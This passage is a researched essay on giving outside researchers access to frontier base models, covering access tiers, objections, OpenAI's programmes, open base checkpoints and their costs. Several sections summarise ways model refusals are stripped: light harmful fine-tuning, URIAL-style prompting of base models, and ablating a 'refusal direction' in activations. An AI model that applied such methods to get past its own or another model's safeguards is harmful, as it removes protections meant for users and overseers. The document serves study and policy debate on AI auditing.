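Researchers with new questions about a base model need the developer to keep it running and let them use it. Toby Shevlane, who studies AI governance, called the general idea structured access, meaning "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", set up so that the user can't do harm with the system or copy it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what safety researchers would need from such an arrangement. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, asked a similar question about auditors, who test AI systems for risks. Neither paper is mainly about base models, but together they make most of the case for giving outsiders access to the base versions of frontier models, the most capable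 models of the day.

### Forms of access

The table lists six forms of access, roughly in order of how much control the developer gives up.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a chat model | Send prompts and read the replies | How often does the product refuse a dangerous request? |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each next token was | How sure was the model of its answer? |
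| Sampling from the base model | Get text from before post-training | Did post-training cause this behaviour? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Can a little training bring back an ability that the model seems to lack? |
| Activations | Read and change the numbers inside the network as it runs | Does the network register a user's politics? |
| Weights | Copy the parameters and run anything on them | Do the results hold up after the developer retires the model? |

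Casper and colleagues use the term black-box access for sending queries and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access opens the whole network. They also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can run any computation on the model but can't copy its parameters.

Base models don't fit neatly into this order because the other rows describe what a researcher can do to a model, while this row describes which model they get. Bucknall and Trager put it in a separate category, access to "model families", meaning sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. A developer could let researchers only sample from a base model, or let them inspect every part of it. Even a researcher who has a chat model's weights doesn't have its base model.

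Some experiments need both the base and chat versions of a model. Lin and colleagues measured how highly the base version of Llama 2 ranked each token its chat version chose, which required the base model's probabilities for tokens they supplied. Someone who could only sample from the two versions of GPT-4 couldn't repeat that measurement on them. Reading a forecast directly from the next-token distribution also requires a base model's probabilities, though a researcher who has only samples can estimate the forecast by counting how often each outcome appears.

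Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers to find out what access each field needs. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's inner workings, needs the most. One interviewee said that "you'd need everything", including full access to the model's code. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. Evaluations of what models can do mostly needed only sampling, but evaluation and alignment papers both made heavy use of model families.

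Fine-tuning through a company's service is weaker than it sounds. In *Impressions from base GPT-4*, a LessWrong thread that began in November 2023, Gwern argues that OpenAI's service adjusts a model only lightly and hides some of the details. If a model still can't do something after such training, a researcher has learned little, as with a failed prompt. Bucknall and Trager likewise want developers to disclose how their fine-tuning works.

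### The argument for access

The case for opening frontier base models needs four premises:

1. Some important questions require the model as it was before post-training.
2. The base models that outsiders can already get are not good enough substitutes.
3. People outside the company should be able to investigate these questions.
4. A developer can let them do so at an acceptable risk and cost.

OpenAI's own results support the first premise. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids attractive but false answers, many of them common sayings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and a large gap appeared after RLHF. An outsider who has only the chat version can measure the final score but can't tell which stage of training produced it. Jerry Wei and colleagues had this problem in their study of flipped labels, where they left InstructGPT out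 of one comparison with GPT-3 because they couldn't establish that the two had the same base model.

Outside researchers need base models for fewer questions than supporters of access sometimes imply, because anyone who wants to know how a product behaves should test the product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because a system is easy to query repeatedly, the results reflect what it does in practice, and the risks are smaller than with deeper access. The base model matters for finding out where a behaviour came from, or what information a model retains but refuses to give. That information can resurface, since Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. They also say that auditors can judge a developer's fix better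 when they have the model's weights from before and after it, which for post-training would include the base model.

The second premise was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which outsiders could use only through an API. One gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words, then using x and y instead. GPT-4 did this easily, but GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, struggled. Since then, Meta has released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, including a base version. The premise still holds in part, because a downloadable model can substitute for a frontier one only in research on abilities that both have.

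Of the 37 company papers that Bucknall and Trager counted, 26 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took up, and one recalled projects their laboratory had dropped for this reason.

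This is decent evidence that access shapes research, though the sample leans towards companies. Bucknall and Trager began with publications from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. A survey also can't show whether the abandoned projects would have produced any findings.

Casper and colleagues also argue for involving outsiders because developers mostly evaluate their own systems and choose what to publish. When outsiders can send only queries, a developer who knows their tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries can also prove that a failure exists but not that none does. For instance, an auditor might worry that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier trained on the model's activations couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be better evidence of even treatment than any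 number of sample conversations. This argument supports deep access to whichever model is under audit, usually the chat model, and supports base access only when the audit also covers post-training.

### The missing refusals

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. One objection is that a base model hasn't learned to refuse. The LessWrong thread quotes press accounts of GPT-4 before its safety training, when testers got it to explain how to make explosives at home and to help plan an attack. But these accounts are weak evidence about the base model, because Nathan Labenz, one of the testers, says the early version he used had already been through RLHF, which had trained it to be "purely helpful". Such a model follows a dangerous request directly, whereas a base model might continue the text with more requests.

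A determined person could still get a base model to answer harmful requests. URIAL showed that about 1,000 tokens of examples can make a base model answer much like an assistant, and those examples need not include a refusal. A frontier base model would therefore be about as dangerous as a frontier chat model that never refuses, though slightly harder to use.

The main reply is to select who gets access. Bucknall and Trager propose tiers, in which most researchers get limited access and a few trusted ones get deeper access, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research would review each application. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that someone would have to settle difficult questions, such as who belongs in which tier and what counts as research.

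OpenAI already vets people for some biology work. Its *Life science research special access program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on topics that could help either medicine or weapons. OpenAI first considers their safety and security controls and intended use, and it still blocks answers about weapons. The contract in its *Trusted access for biology research* limits customers to the uses in their approved application and treats a false statement on the form as a material breach. OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to institutions approved through its *Request access*.

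These programmes show that a developer will loosen a model's restrictions for people it has checked, but not that the checks stop misuse. A base model is a harder case because it has no trained refusals, so any blocking would have to come from separate software that screens prompts and outputs. Logging should still work better here than it did for AI Dungeon. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of the prompts in a 10,000-prompt experiment, a reviewer has about 100 to read, and the researcher has already explained what the experiment is for.

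Developers also accept a similar risk when they sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI has for years, because customers may be able to use it to remove a chat model's refusals. A developer that allows this can't use the lack of refusals as its only reason to withhold base models, unless it monitors fine-tuning in a way that wouldn't work for base models.

### Copying, cost and training data

Bucknall and Trager concede that even plain sampling can contribute to model imitation, in which a rival cheaply improves a weaker model by training it on a stronger model's outputs. They also warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate a model's weights without much difficulty. The risk therefore depends heavily on the form of access, and sampling from a base model is one of the less risky forms.

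A limit on tokens would reduce the risk further. An experiment the size of the archive in the previous section would use 5 million tokens, about a three-millionth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B and far too few to rebuild a frontier model's pretraining. A few million tokens might be enough to copy how a chat model answers, since OpenAI used only about 13,000 prompts to teach GPT-3 to imitate good answers. But a base model has no trained way of answering to copy, and developers already sell the outputs of their chat models. Token probabilities carry more information than the text, so a developer worried about copying could release them only for tokens the researcher chose in advance.

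For deeper access, Casper and colleagues suggest that researchers work on site, on the developer's machines, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or more inspectors work at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues think auditors might even leak less than employees, because AI companies regularly hire each other's staff. But they doubt that a company could hold outsiders to its rules as firmly as employees without some legal backing, such as the professional standards and conflict-of-interest law that apply to financial auditors.

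Another design gives auditors a mock version of the model and its data. They write their tests on the mock, and the developer runs them on the real model and data. That would suit a base-model experiment with fixed prompts, which a researcher could develop on a small open model first. It would work poorly for exploration, because someone steering a base model has to read each continuation before writing the next prompt. Casper and colleagues consider how to make interfaces both flexible and secure an open research problem.

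Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. Running the previous section's hypothetical model all year would cost about $140,000. Running it for only one week each quarter, and doing all the approved experiments then, would cut the processor cost to about $11,000 a year. Frontier models need more hardware, but the same schedule would still save more than 90%. The estimate leaves out staff to check applicants, secure the system and answer questions, who might well cost more than the processors. Bucknall and Trager expect developers to be reluctant to provide access unless outside research benefits them.

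The last objection is that a base model can reveal its training data. If a researcher gives it the first paragraph of a newspaper article and it continues word for word, the article was probably in the training set, perhaps many times over. Personal information could leak in the same way. Chat models can leak text too, but base models are easier to test because pretraining teaches them to continue documents. Courts were still debating whether training on copyrighted work is lawful when Casper and colleagues wrote, and Bucknall and Trager list legal trouble over data among the barriers to sharing.

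That is a reason for an auditor to have the model. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may need the training data itself to judge whether a developer respected copyright. A company could instead screen outputs for long passages that match its training set, or make researchers promise confidentiality. But screening would remove the passages a copyright researcher wants to study, and confidentiality could stop researchers from publishing, as Bucknall and Trager acknowledge. No solution fully satisfies both sides, because the developer's legal risk is one of the things an outsider might want to measure.

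### GPT-4's base model

OpenAI has tried a limited form of base-model access. In March 2023, Sam Altman responded to protests over the Codex shutdown by writing, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. He also offered researchers the GPT-4 base model.

Researchers could apply for access to GPT-4 base through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. On an early form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, applicants selected from the "models available for researchers" and gave their research questions, design, budget, timeline and the number of people who needed access. A later applicant listed three choices, GPT-4 access, GPT-4 base access and GPT-4 fine-tuning, in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Researcher Access Grant*. The applicant found the list odd because GPT-4o mini, a newer chat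 model, was cheaper and in their view better, but it was the most useful list OpenAI had offered for someone studying base models. Base access and fine-tuning also match two of the five features that Bucknall and Trager recommend for research interfaces. The others are token probabilities with a choice of sampling rules, information about the model, and versions that stay available after newer ones come out.

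Few people seem to have received access. The person who started the LessWrong thread said that OpenAI gave access "very selectively" and that they had never seen a discussion of the model. Janus, who had access, replied with impressions taken mostly from Discord messages and rated the model far above code-davinci-002, but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any outputs.

A friend who worked at OpenAI sent the humorist Simon Rich headlines that the model had written in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, such as "Girlfriend loves you for who you pretended to be." Rich quoted some of the model's writing in *Time* in August 2023, under the name "base4". According to Gwern, who collected these examples in the thread, base4 was GPT-4's base model. Rich therefore got some of its text into print through a personal contact, while a specialist with official access was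 asking permission. An independent board of the kind Bucknall and Trager propose could at least apply the same rule to both.

### What researchers can get in 2026

OpenAI reopened the Researcher Access Program in February 2025 "after making updates". As of August 2026 it offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits to spend on "any of our publicly available models". Until 28 September 2026 those models included davinci-002. At its price, $1,000 would have bought 500 million tokens, a hundred times what the experiment above needs. Since then, researchers have not been able to spend the credits on any base model. The programme's description no longer mentions GPT-4's base model, and OpenAI doesn't explain there what happened to the people who had access to it.

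OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* now answers two questions that Kapoor and Narayanan raised about Codex: who can apply and how long approval takes. Applicants must be affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or be a nonprofit that does research. This excludes the independent enthusiasts who did much of the early work on base models. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and issues credits four to six weeks later, so someone who just misses a review could wait four and a half months. Safety researchers must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and those who lose their accounts over their research have to appeal.

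The programme's listed interests include how models work "mechanistically", but its credits buy only what any customer can buy. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that this kind of research needs access to a model's internals.

OpenAI's newer academic programme is much larger but doesn't include a base model either. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises 100,000 researchers free access through 2027 to the GPT-5.6 family of models in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, starting with 10,000 researchers in the summer of 2026. Codex is now a coding product built on post-trained models, unlike the Codex models of 2021. As Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* points out, the programme is for people who use AI in mathematics and science, and it doesn't provide the access to weights and training data that is a central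 request of people who study AI itself.

The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research, so money doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's *Custom models* also offered selected organisations a team of its researchers to modify every step of GPT-4's training for them, including by doing extra pretraining. Customers needed billions of tokens of their own data, and OpenAI's team stayed in charge of the model. If OpenAI could arrange this, it could probably also let vetted researchers sample from a base model.

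Outside auditors had no better access than academics when Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024. As far as the public knew, auditors of the leading models could only send queries and read limited documents, such as the summaries that developers publish with a model. In 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly defend keeping model weights private as a way to prevent misuse, and researchers reply that limited access hampers independent tests of safety and behaviour. The companies' argument is reasonable for weights, which nobody can take back after a leak, but it doesn't apply to letting researchers sample from a base model on the developer's own machines, where the developer can log every prompt and close an account at any time.

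Researchers can avoid asking permission by using an open-weight base model, but they may still depend on a company to host it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The model became unavailable there before the main round of data collection, so the paper's results for it come from an earlier dataset gathered in February.

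## Downloadable base checkpoints: who releases them and how raw they are

Anyone who downloads a base checkpoint, a copy of a model's parameters saved before post-training, can keep using it after its developer has moved on to newer models. But even before post-training, a model has often been trained on instructions, solved problems and text written by chatbots, because pretraining data now often includes them.

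### What a base model may already have read

A model that learns to predict a million solved maths problems has the same training objective as one that learns to predict old web pages. Both are base models, but they will behave differently. Anyone who wants to know how raw a base model is should ask about four kinds of text:

- chatbot output that people have posted online, which crawlers collect along with everything else
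- web pages that a language model has rewritten, often as questions and answers
- instruction data (requests paired with good responses) that the developer has mixed into the pretraining text
- the selected maths, code and reference text used in mid-training, the late phase of pretraining, when many developers also "anneal" the model by gradually reducing the size of each adjustment to its parameters

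Filtering the pretraining data also affects how raw a model is. OpenAI removed some harmful material about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons before pretraining gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, according to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

Base models differ a lot in how much chat and instruction data their pretraining included. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which was compiled before chatbot transcripts were common, while the pretraining text for Ai2's OLMo 2 includes some. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, chose the two families partly for this contrast. According to Qwen2's technical report, Alibaba went further and deliberately mixed instruction data into pretraining. Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining probably included little or no instruction data, according to *BLEUBERI* (2025), a study that trained base models to follow instructions. The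 researchers had to train Llama on 50,000 examples before it could handle chat-style prompts, but they started directly from the base versions of Qwen2.5.

*Position* (2025), a paper about testing base models on reasoning, accepts that instruction data often gets into pretraining, sometimes by accident. It argues that pretraining data still differs in an important way, because developers choose post-training examples for their good answers, whereas nobody deliberately removes faulty reasoning and wrong answers from pretraining text. This is a fair description of web text, but it becomes less accurate as developers replace web text with material they have selected or generated.

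### Trinity Large

Arcee AI, a US start-up, made these differences unusually visible in January 2026 by publishing two base checkpoints from one training run. The model, Trinity Large, has about 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers are divided into sub-networks called experts. Each of these layers has 256 experts and uses four for any one token, so only about 13 billion parameters are active at a time.

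Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 Nvidia processors. The whole effort, which produced four models in six months, cost $20 million including salaries, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*. Arcee released three versions of the large model:

- TrueBase is a copy from the 10-trillion-token mark, before any annealing.
- Base is the model after all 17 trillion tokens, annealing, and extra training on long documents.
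- Preview is a chat model, made from the same run with light post-training.

Arcee AI said that most base releases have "some instruction data baked in" and that TrueBase has none. The model card (the description a developer publishes with a model) for *Trinity-Large-Base* also lists "None" under instruction data for the 17-trillion-token version. But *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the card. It says the 117 billion tokens used for training on long documents included FLAN, a well-known collection of instruction data, along with instruction-style maths and code, to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions and learn from examples.

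The instruction data is only part of those 117 billion tokens, which make up about 0.7% of the total. It could still matter, because a little extra training turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and Trinity's instruction data came at the very end of training. TrueBase is therefore the better choice for researchers who need a model without instruction data, regardless of how the other model is described on its card.

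TrueBase's training data also included synthetic text, though. DatologyAI, which prepared Arcee's data, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 20-trillion-token collection, from which Arcee drew its 17 trillion. Most of the synthetic text came from rewriting web pages, sometimes into question-and-answer pairs. Sirovatka and colleagues say that each phase of training used the same mixture with different weights, so TrueBase was almost certainly trained on a good deal of synthetic text. A base model trained on many question-and-answer pairs is more likely than GPT-3 to answer a bare question, even if it was never given an instruction.

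Arcee's two accounts also differ on the sizes of the three training phases. The announcement gives 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, while the technical report gives a ratio of 13 to 4 to 3, or about 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion of the 17 trillion total. Either way, TrueBase comes from the first phase, before the data shifted further towards maths and code.

The scores below show how much changed between the versions. They come from the technical report, the model card for Base, and Arcee AI's model card for the earlier checkpoint, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*. The prompts for the base versions included solved examples, but Preview is a chat model, so its scores aren't strictly comparable.

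| Test | TrueBase | Base | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 81.0 | 83.3 | – |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 88.1 | 90.1 | – |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 51.6 | 66.0 | 75.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 40.9 | 43.9 | 63.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.4 | 91.4 | – |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 48.2 | 65.2 | – |

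Scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed over the last 7 trillion tokens, but maths scores rose by 11 to 17 points. The shift in data probably explains much of this, but its effect can't be separated from those of the annealing and the extra training using the scores alone. The same maths experiment could therefore give very different results on the two checkpoints, even if a researcher calls both "Trinity base".

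### Looking for the assistant in a base model

Most developers publish too little about their data for an outsider to judge from documents how raw a base model is, so the alternative is to test the model's behaviour. One test is whether it refuses requests, which many people assumed models learned to do only in post-training.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong post, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted how many outputs began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%.

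Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text could explain this, but so could the prompt. The researchers labelled the reply as coming from an assistant, and a document in which someone asks an assistant for help with a crime may well continue with a refusal. LLaMA 1 supports the second explanation, because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half the requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. A commenter then tested a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, which refused 13% of the requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. The refusal rate therefore depends partly on how strongly the prompt suggests an assistant.

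The researchers also averaged each model's activations over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate above 88%. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 nearly eliminated their refusals, so post-training apparently strengthened something these two models had already learned in pretraining. Removing the direction didn't work in LLaMA 1. This may mean that newer pretraining data makes a base model more like its chat version, or only that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model.

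As described earlier, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B does almost as well when the URIAL prompt contains only the answers and not the requests. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) found that this also holds for Gemma 2 9B, and for unsafe requests when one of the answers is a refusal. Llama did this even though its training data probably included very little instruction data.

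Šekrst measured a different trait, how models talk about themselves. She collected about 90,000 continuations from 66 pretraining checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo 2 families and three stages of OLMo 2's post-training. She also searched the training text for the usual formula chatbots use to deny being conscious. The formula was almost absent from the pretraining text, even though OLMo 2's included chatbot transcripts, but it was frequent in the example dialogues used afterwards. Those dialogues came to about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining, yet training on them made the model talk about itself as an AI by default.

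This is better evidence than most, because Šekrst could check the training text. It suggests that a few stray transcripts don't turn a base model into an assistant. But her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a larger model might pick up more from rare text. She also found that the tuned models went back to much of their base behaviour when she left out the chat template, so even a chat model's habits depend heavily on the format of the prompt.

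Prompting a base model with a chat template is another possible test of how raw it is, since a model that never saw the template's markers in training should have trouble with them. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled Qwen's chat template without trouble. But in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The two models differ in generation and size, so it isn't safe to assume that every base model from one company is equally raw.

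Recent base models don't work as agents without further help, even when their pretraining included some instruction data. *ContractBench* (2026) tested ten of them, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, on 33 tasks that require calling software tools, and all ten scored 0%. They may still have the underlying ability, since the test didn't include solved examples showing them the tool-call format.

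*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) had models continue human texts and measured how far the style drifted. OpenAI's davinci-002 did very well, which the researchers think is partly because it was the last model in the study trained without synthetic text from earlier models. But the base version of Llama 3.1, a newer model, did best overall, so chatbot text in the pretraining data doesn't seem to damage a base model's style much, at least in the amounts Llama 3.1 received.

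A better test of rawness than any of these would be to give the model prompts that don't mention an assistant, such as half a forum post or the first page of a diary, and count how often the continuation turns into a chatbot's reply. Pythia would give a baseline from before chatbots were common.

### Who publishes what

The table covers eight developers, which differ in how much they give researchers. Some of the models already have successors, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

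| Model | Released | Largest size (parameters) | Base checkpoint | Intermediate checkpoints and data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Yes, for both sizes | Neither | MIT |
| Arcee Trinity Large | January 2026 | 398 billion | Yes | One checkpoint (TrueBase), no data | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | Some smaller sizes only | Neither | Apache 2.0 |
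| Z.ai GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | For the older GLM-4.5 | Neither | Unrestricted, per Epoch AI |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | 117 billion | No | Neither | Apache 2.0 |
| IFM K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 375 billion | Probably, among the intermediate checkpoints | Both | Not reported |
| Ai2 Olmicro | November 2026 | 2.7 billion | Yes | Checkpoints throughout training | Not stated in the announcement |
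| OpenEuroLLM Prelude 9B | December 2026 | 9 billion | Yes | Both, with some data still to come | Apache 2.0 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published the largest base checkpoint in the table. DeepSeek (2026) released V4 on 24 April in two sizes, Pro and Flash, and its Hugging Face collection offers a base version of each for download. The documentation describes the pretraining data only as public and licensed text, so nobody outside the company can say how raw the checkpoints are. The data may contain as much instruction text as Qwen2's did, or almost none.

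*ContractBench* reports that Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 models, with 27 billion and 397 billion parameters, are available only in instruction-tuned form, although the researchers did get base versions with 4 billion and 9 billion. Researchers therefore can't compare Alibaba's strongest open model before and after instruction tuning. It is also harder to study how base models change with size, a question for which davinci and its smaller counterparts were once useful.

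The shortage affects model-builders too. When Arcee compared Trinity Large Base with other open base models, it chose GLM-4.5, which Z.ai had already replaced with stronger models. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes that Arcee had little choice, because "many companies only share their fine-tuned models these days". Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K2.5 by further pretraining its earlier Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, so it must have had a base version at some point, whether or not outsiders could download it.

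Google, Meta and Mistral have all published base checkpoints. The studies above used the base version of Google's Gemma 2, and *ContractBench* used Mistral's Ministral 3 at up to 14 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is still one of the largest base models anyone can download, but Meta offers Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through an API. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that Google moved Gemma 4 to the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, after years of custom terms.

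Researchers need more than a model's parameters to trace where a behaviour came from. The most useful releases for this come from research institutes. IFM in Abu Dhabi released six K2 Horizon models with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints, according to Reuters. If the data is complete, a researcher could repeat Šekrst's search on a model more than 250 times the size of her largest.

OpenEuroLLM, a research consortium part-funded by the European Union, trained Prelude 9B on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, including text from Nvidia's web collection Nemotron-CC. Like Arcee, it released checkpoints from before and after annealing, and it also released training data and logs. Unfortunately, the annealing data, where instruction-like text is most likely to appear, was still to come when the model was announced.

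### Reasons for and against release

Developers who publish base checkpoints mostly give scientific reasons. Arcee wanted to give researchers "a real baseline to probe, ablate, or just observe", and recommends TrueBase for studying what pretraining does and Base for further training. Ai2 argues that researchers need more than the final parameters, and that Pythia, the usual choice for studying how models develop, dates from 2023 and no longer resembles current models. Ai2's Olmicro suite has models in five sizes with the same design and training recipe, so researchers can compare sizes or continue training from an early checkpoint with a different recipe. Eric Xing, who founded IFM, told Reuters that he wanted to set a reference point for open releases and to show policymakers that open models can perform competitively.

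Developers who withhold base checkpoints rarely explain why. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss describes two post-trained models and gives no reason for omitting a base version. It does discuss the risk that someone could train the models further for harmful purposes. To test this, OpenAI made versions of gpt-oss-120b that specialised in biology and cybersecurity and didn't refuse requests. It concluded that even these didn't reach "high" capability under its safety framework.

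That result weakens the safety case for withholding the base version of this model. A base checkpoint would have been another way to get a model without trained refusals, and OpenAI had already judged such a model safe enough for the public to make. VentureBeat reports that one researcher has altered the smaller gpt-oss model so that it continues plain text. But a safety argument could still apply to stronger models. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since a base checkpoint is a convenient starting point for a rival's product, although OpenAI's licence already lets rivals build on the tuned models.

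Demand for base checkpoints is low. In May 2026 DeepSeek's collection showed about 11,400 downloads for V4 Pro Base and 2.97 million for the chat version, about 260 times as many. Publishing the base version costs a company little once the files exist, but it brings in few users.

### Running the largest ones

The main obstacle to running a downloaded checkpoint is memory. Software has to load every parameter before the model can produce a token, even in a mixture-of-experts model, because any expert might be needed next. Using only a few of the parameters for each token speeds up computation but doesn't reduce the memory needed.

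Trinity Large needs about 800 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, or 400 at 8 bits. Sirovatka and colleagues ran it at 8 bits on a machine with eight Nvidia H200s, a common data-centre processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. That leaves plenty of room for the working data the model stores about the text it has processed so far.

DeepSeek V4 Pro Base needs about 1,600 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits. That takes at least twelve H200 GPUs, which in practice means two eight-GPU machines with a fast connection between them. Hugging Face counts 1.6 trillion parameters in the base files and 862 billion in the chat files, probably because DeepSeek stores many of the chat version's parameters in a more compact form. If so, the base version is nearly twice as large to download and load. Users can compress it themselves, but this may change the probabilities they want to study.

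At the $2 an hour per processor assumed earlier, sixteen H200s cost $32 an hour, or about $5,400 for a week. The 5-million-token experiment that would have cost $10 on davinci-002 could cost hundreds of dollars on V4 Pro Base once a team has spent a day downloading the files and setting up the software. A university can afford that occasionally, but it is much too expensive for a hobbyist who wants to spend an evening choosing among continuations, as janus did with GPT-3.

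Smaller models are far easier to use. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b fits in 80 gigabytes of memory and the 20-billion-parameter version in 16, both at about 4 bits per parameter. Prelude 9B would need about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. OpenEuroLLM says it works with the standard free software for running models.

A hosting company can spread the cost of a big model over many customers, but hosts mostly serve chat models. OpenAI arranged for many hosts to carry gpt-oss at launch, including Azure, AWS, Cloudflare, Fireworks, Together AI and OpenRouter. Arcee put Preview on OpenRouter for free but named no host for Base or TrueBase. When downloads are as lopsided toward chat models as DeepSeek's, a host has little reason to keep a trillion-parameter base model loaded. If the host drops the model, as happened with Llama 3.1 405B Base on OpenRouter, researchers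 have to rent their own machines or stop using it.

A hosted model can also differ from the downloadable checkpoint. Arcee's own service ran Preview at 8 bits with a 128,000-token context, although the model supports 512,000. Such differences matter more for research on probabilities than for chat, so researchers who use a hosted model should record the host's settings along with the model's name.

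### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers lose some capability when they switch from a company's best model to one they can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

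Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch's margins of error are wide, though. The range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which covers most of the gap.

Other measurements suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 open models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks and concluded that the gap was widening. Brand and Lambert point out that much of this result comes from three benchmarks on which V4 did badly, one of them private. They also think the government's and Epoch's methods are too simple, because neither gives each model the software it was trained to work with.

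Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models?*, which compared them with private benchmarks. But people who run private benchmarks sometimes use open models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a degraded version makes the model look worse than it is, which weakens the comparison. Lambert also doubts that the index scores are representative, and wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that open models are perpetually catching up because closed ones keep making new kinds of task possible.

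All of these figures are for post-trained models. Epoch's table lists names such as "Gemma 4 31B IT", where IT means instruction-tuned, and gives separate entries for models with different amounts of reasoning. Testing post-trained models makes sense because most people use them, and because many benchmarks now involve long reasoning or tools, where a base model can score zero just for not using the right format. The leading closed companies also don't publish their base models, so Epoch can't compare open base checkpoints with theirs.

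The four-month figure therefore doesn't measure the lag between base models. Light post-training raised Trinity Large's GPQA score from 43.9 to 63.3, and a company with more computing power could add far more. If much of closed companies' lead comes from post-training, their base models may be less than four months ahead. But some of the strongest open developers don't release the base versions of their latest models, so the best base checkpoint researchers can download may be further behind than the best open chat model.

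A closed company could settle this without releasing its base model. It could run the model on text written after everyone's training data ended and publish the average loss per character, which is a fairer unit than tokens because each company splits text differently. Anyone could then run the same text through DeepSeek V4 Pro Base or Trinity Large and compare. The test needs no chat template, solved examples or judgment about which answers are good, and it directly measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pretraining trains it to do.

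## Imitating a base model with a chat model

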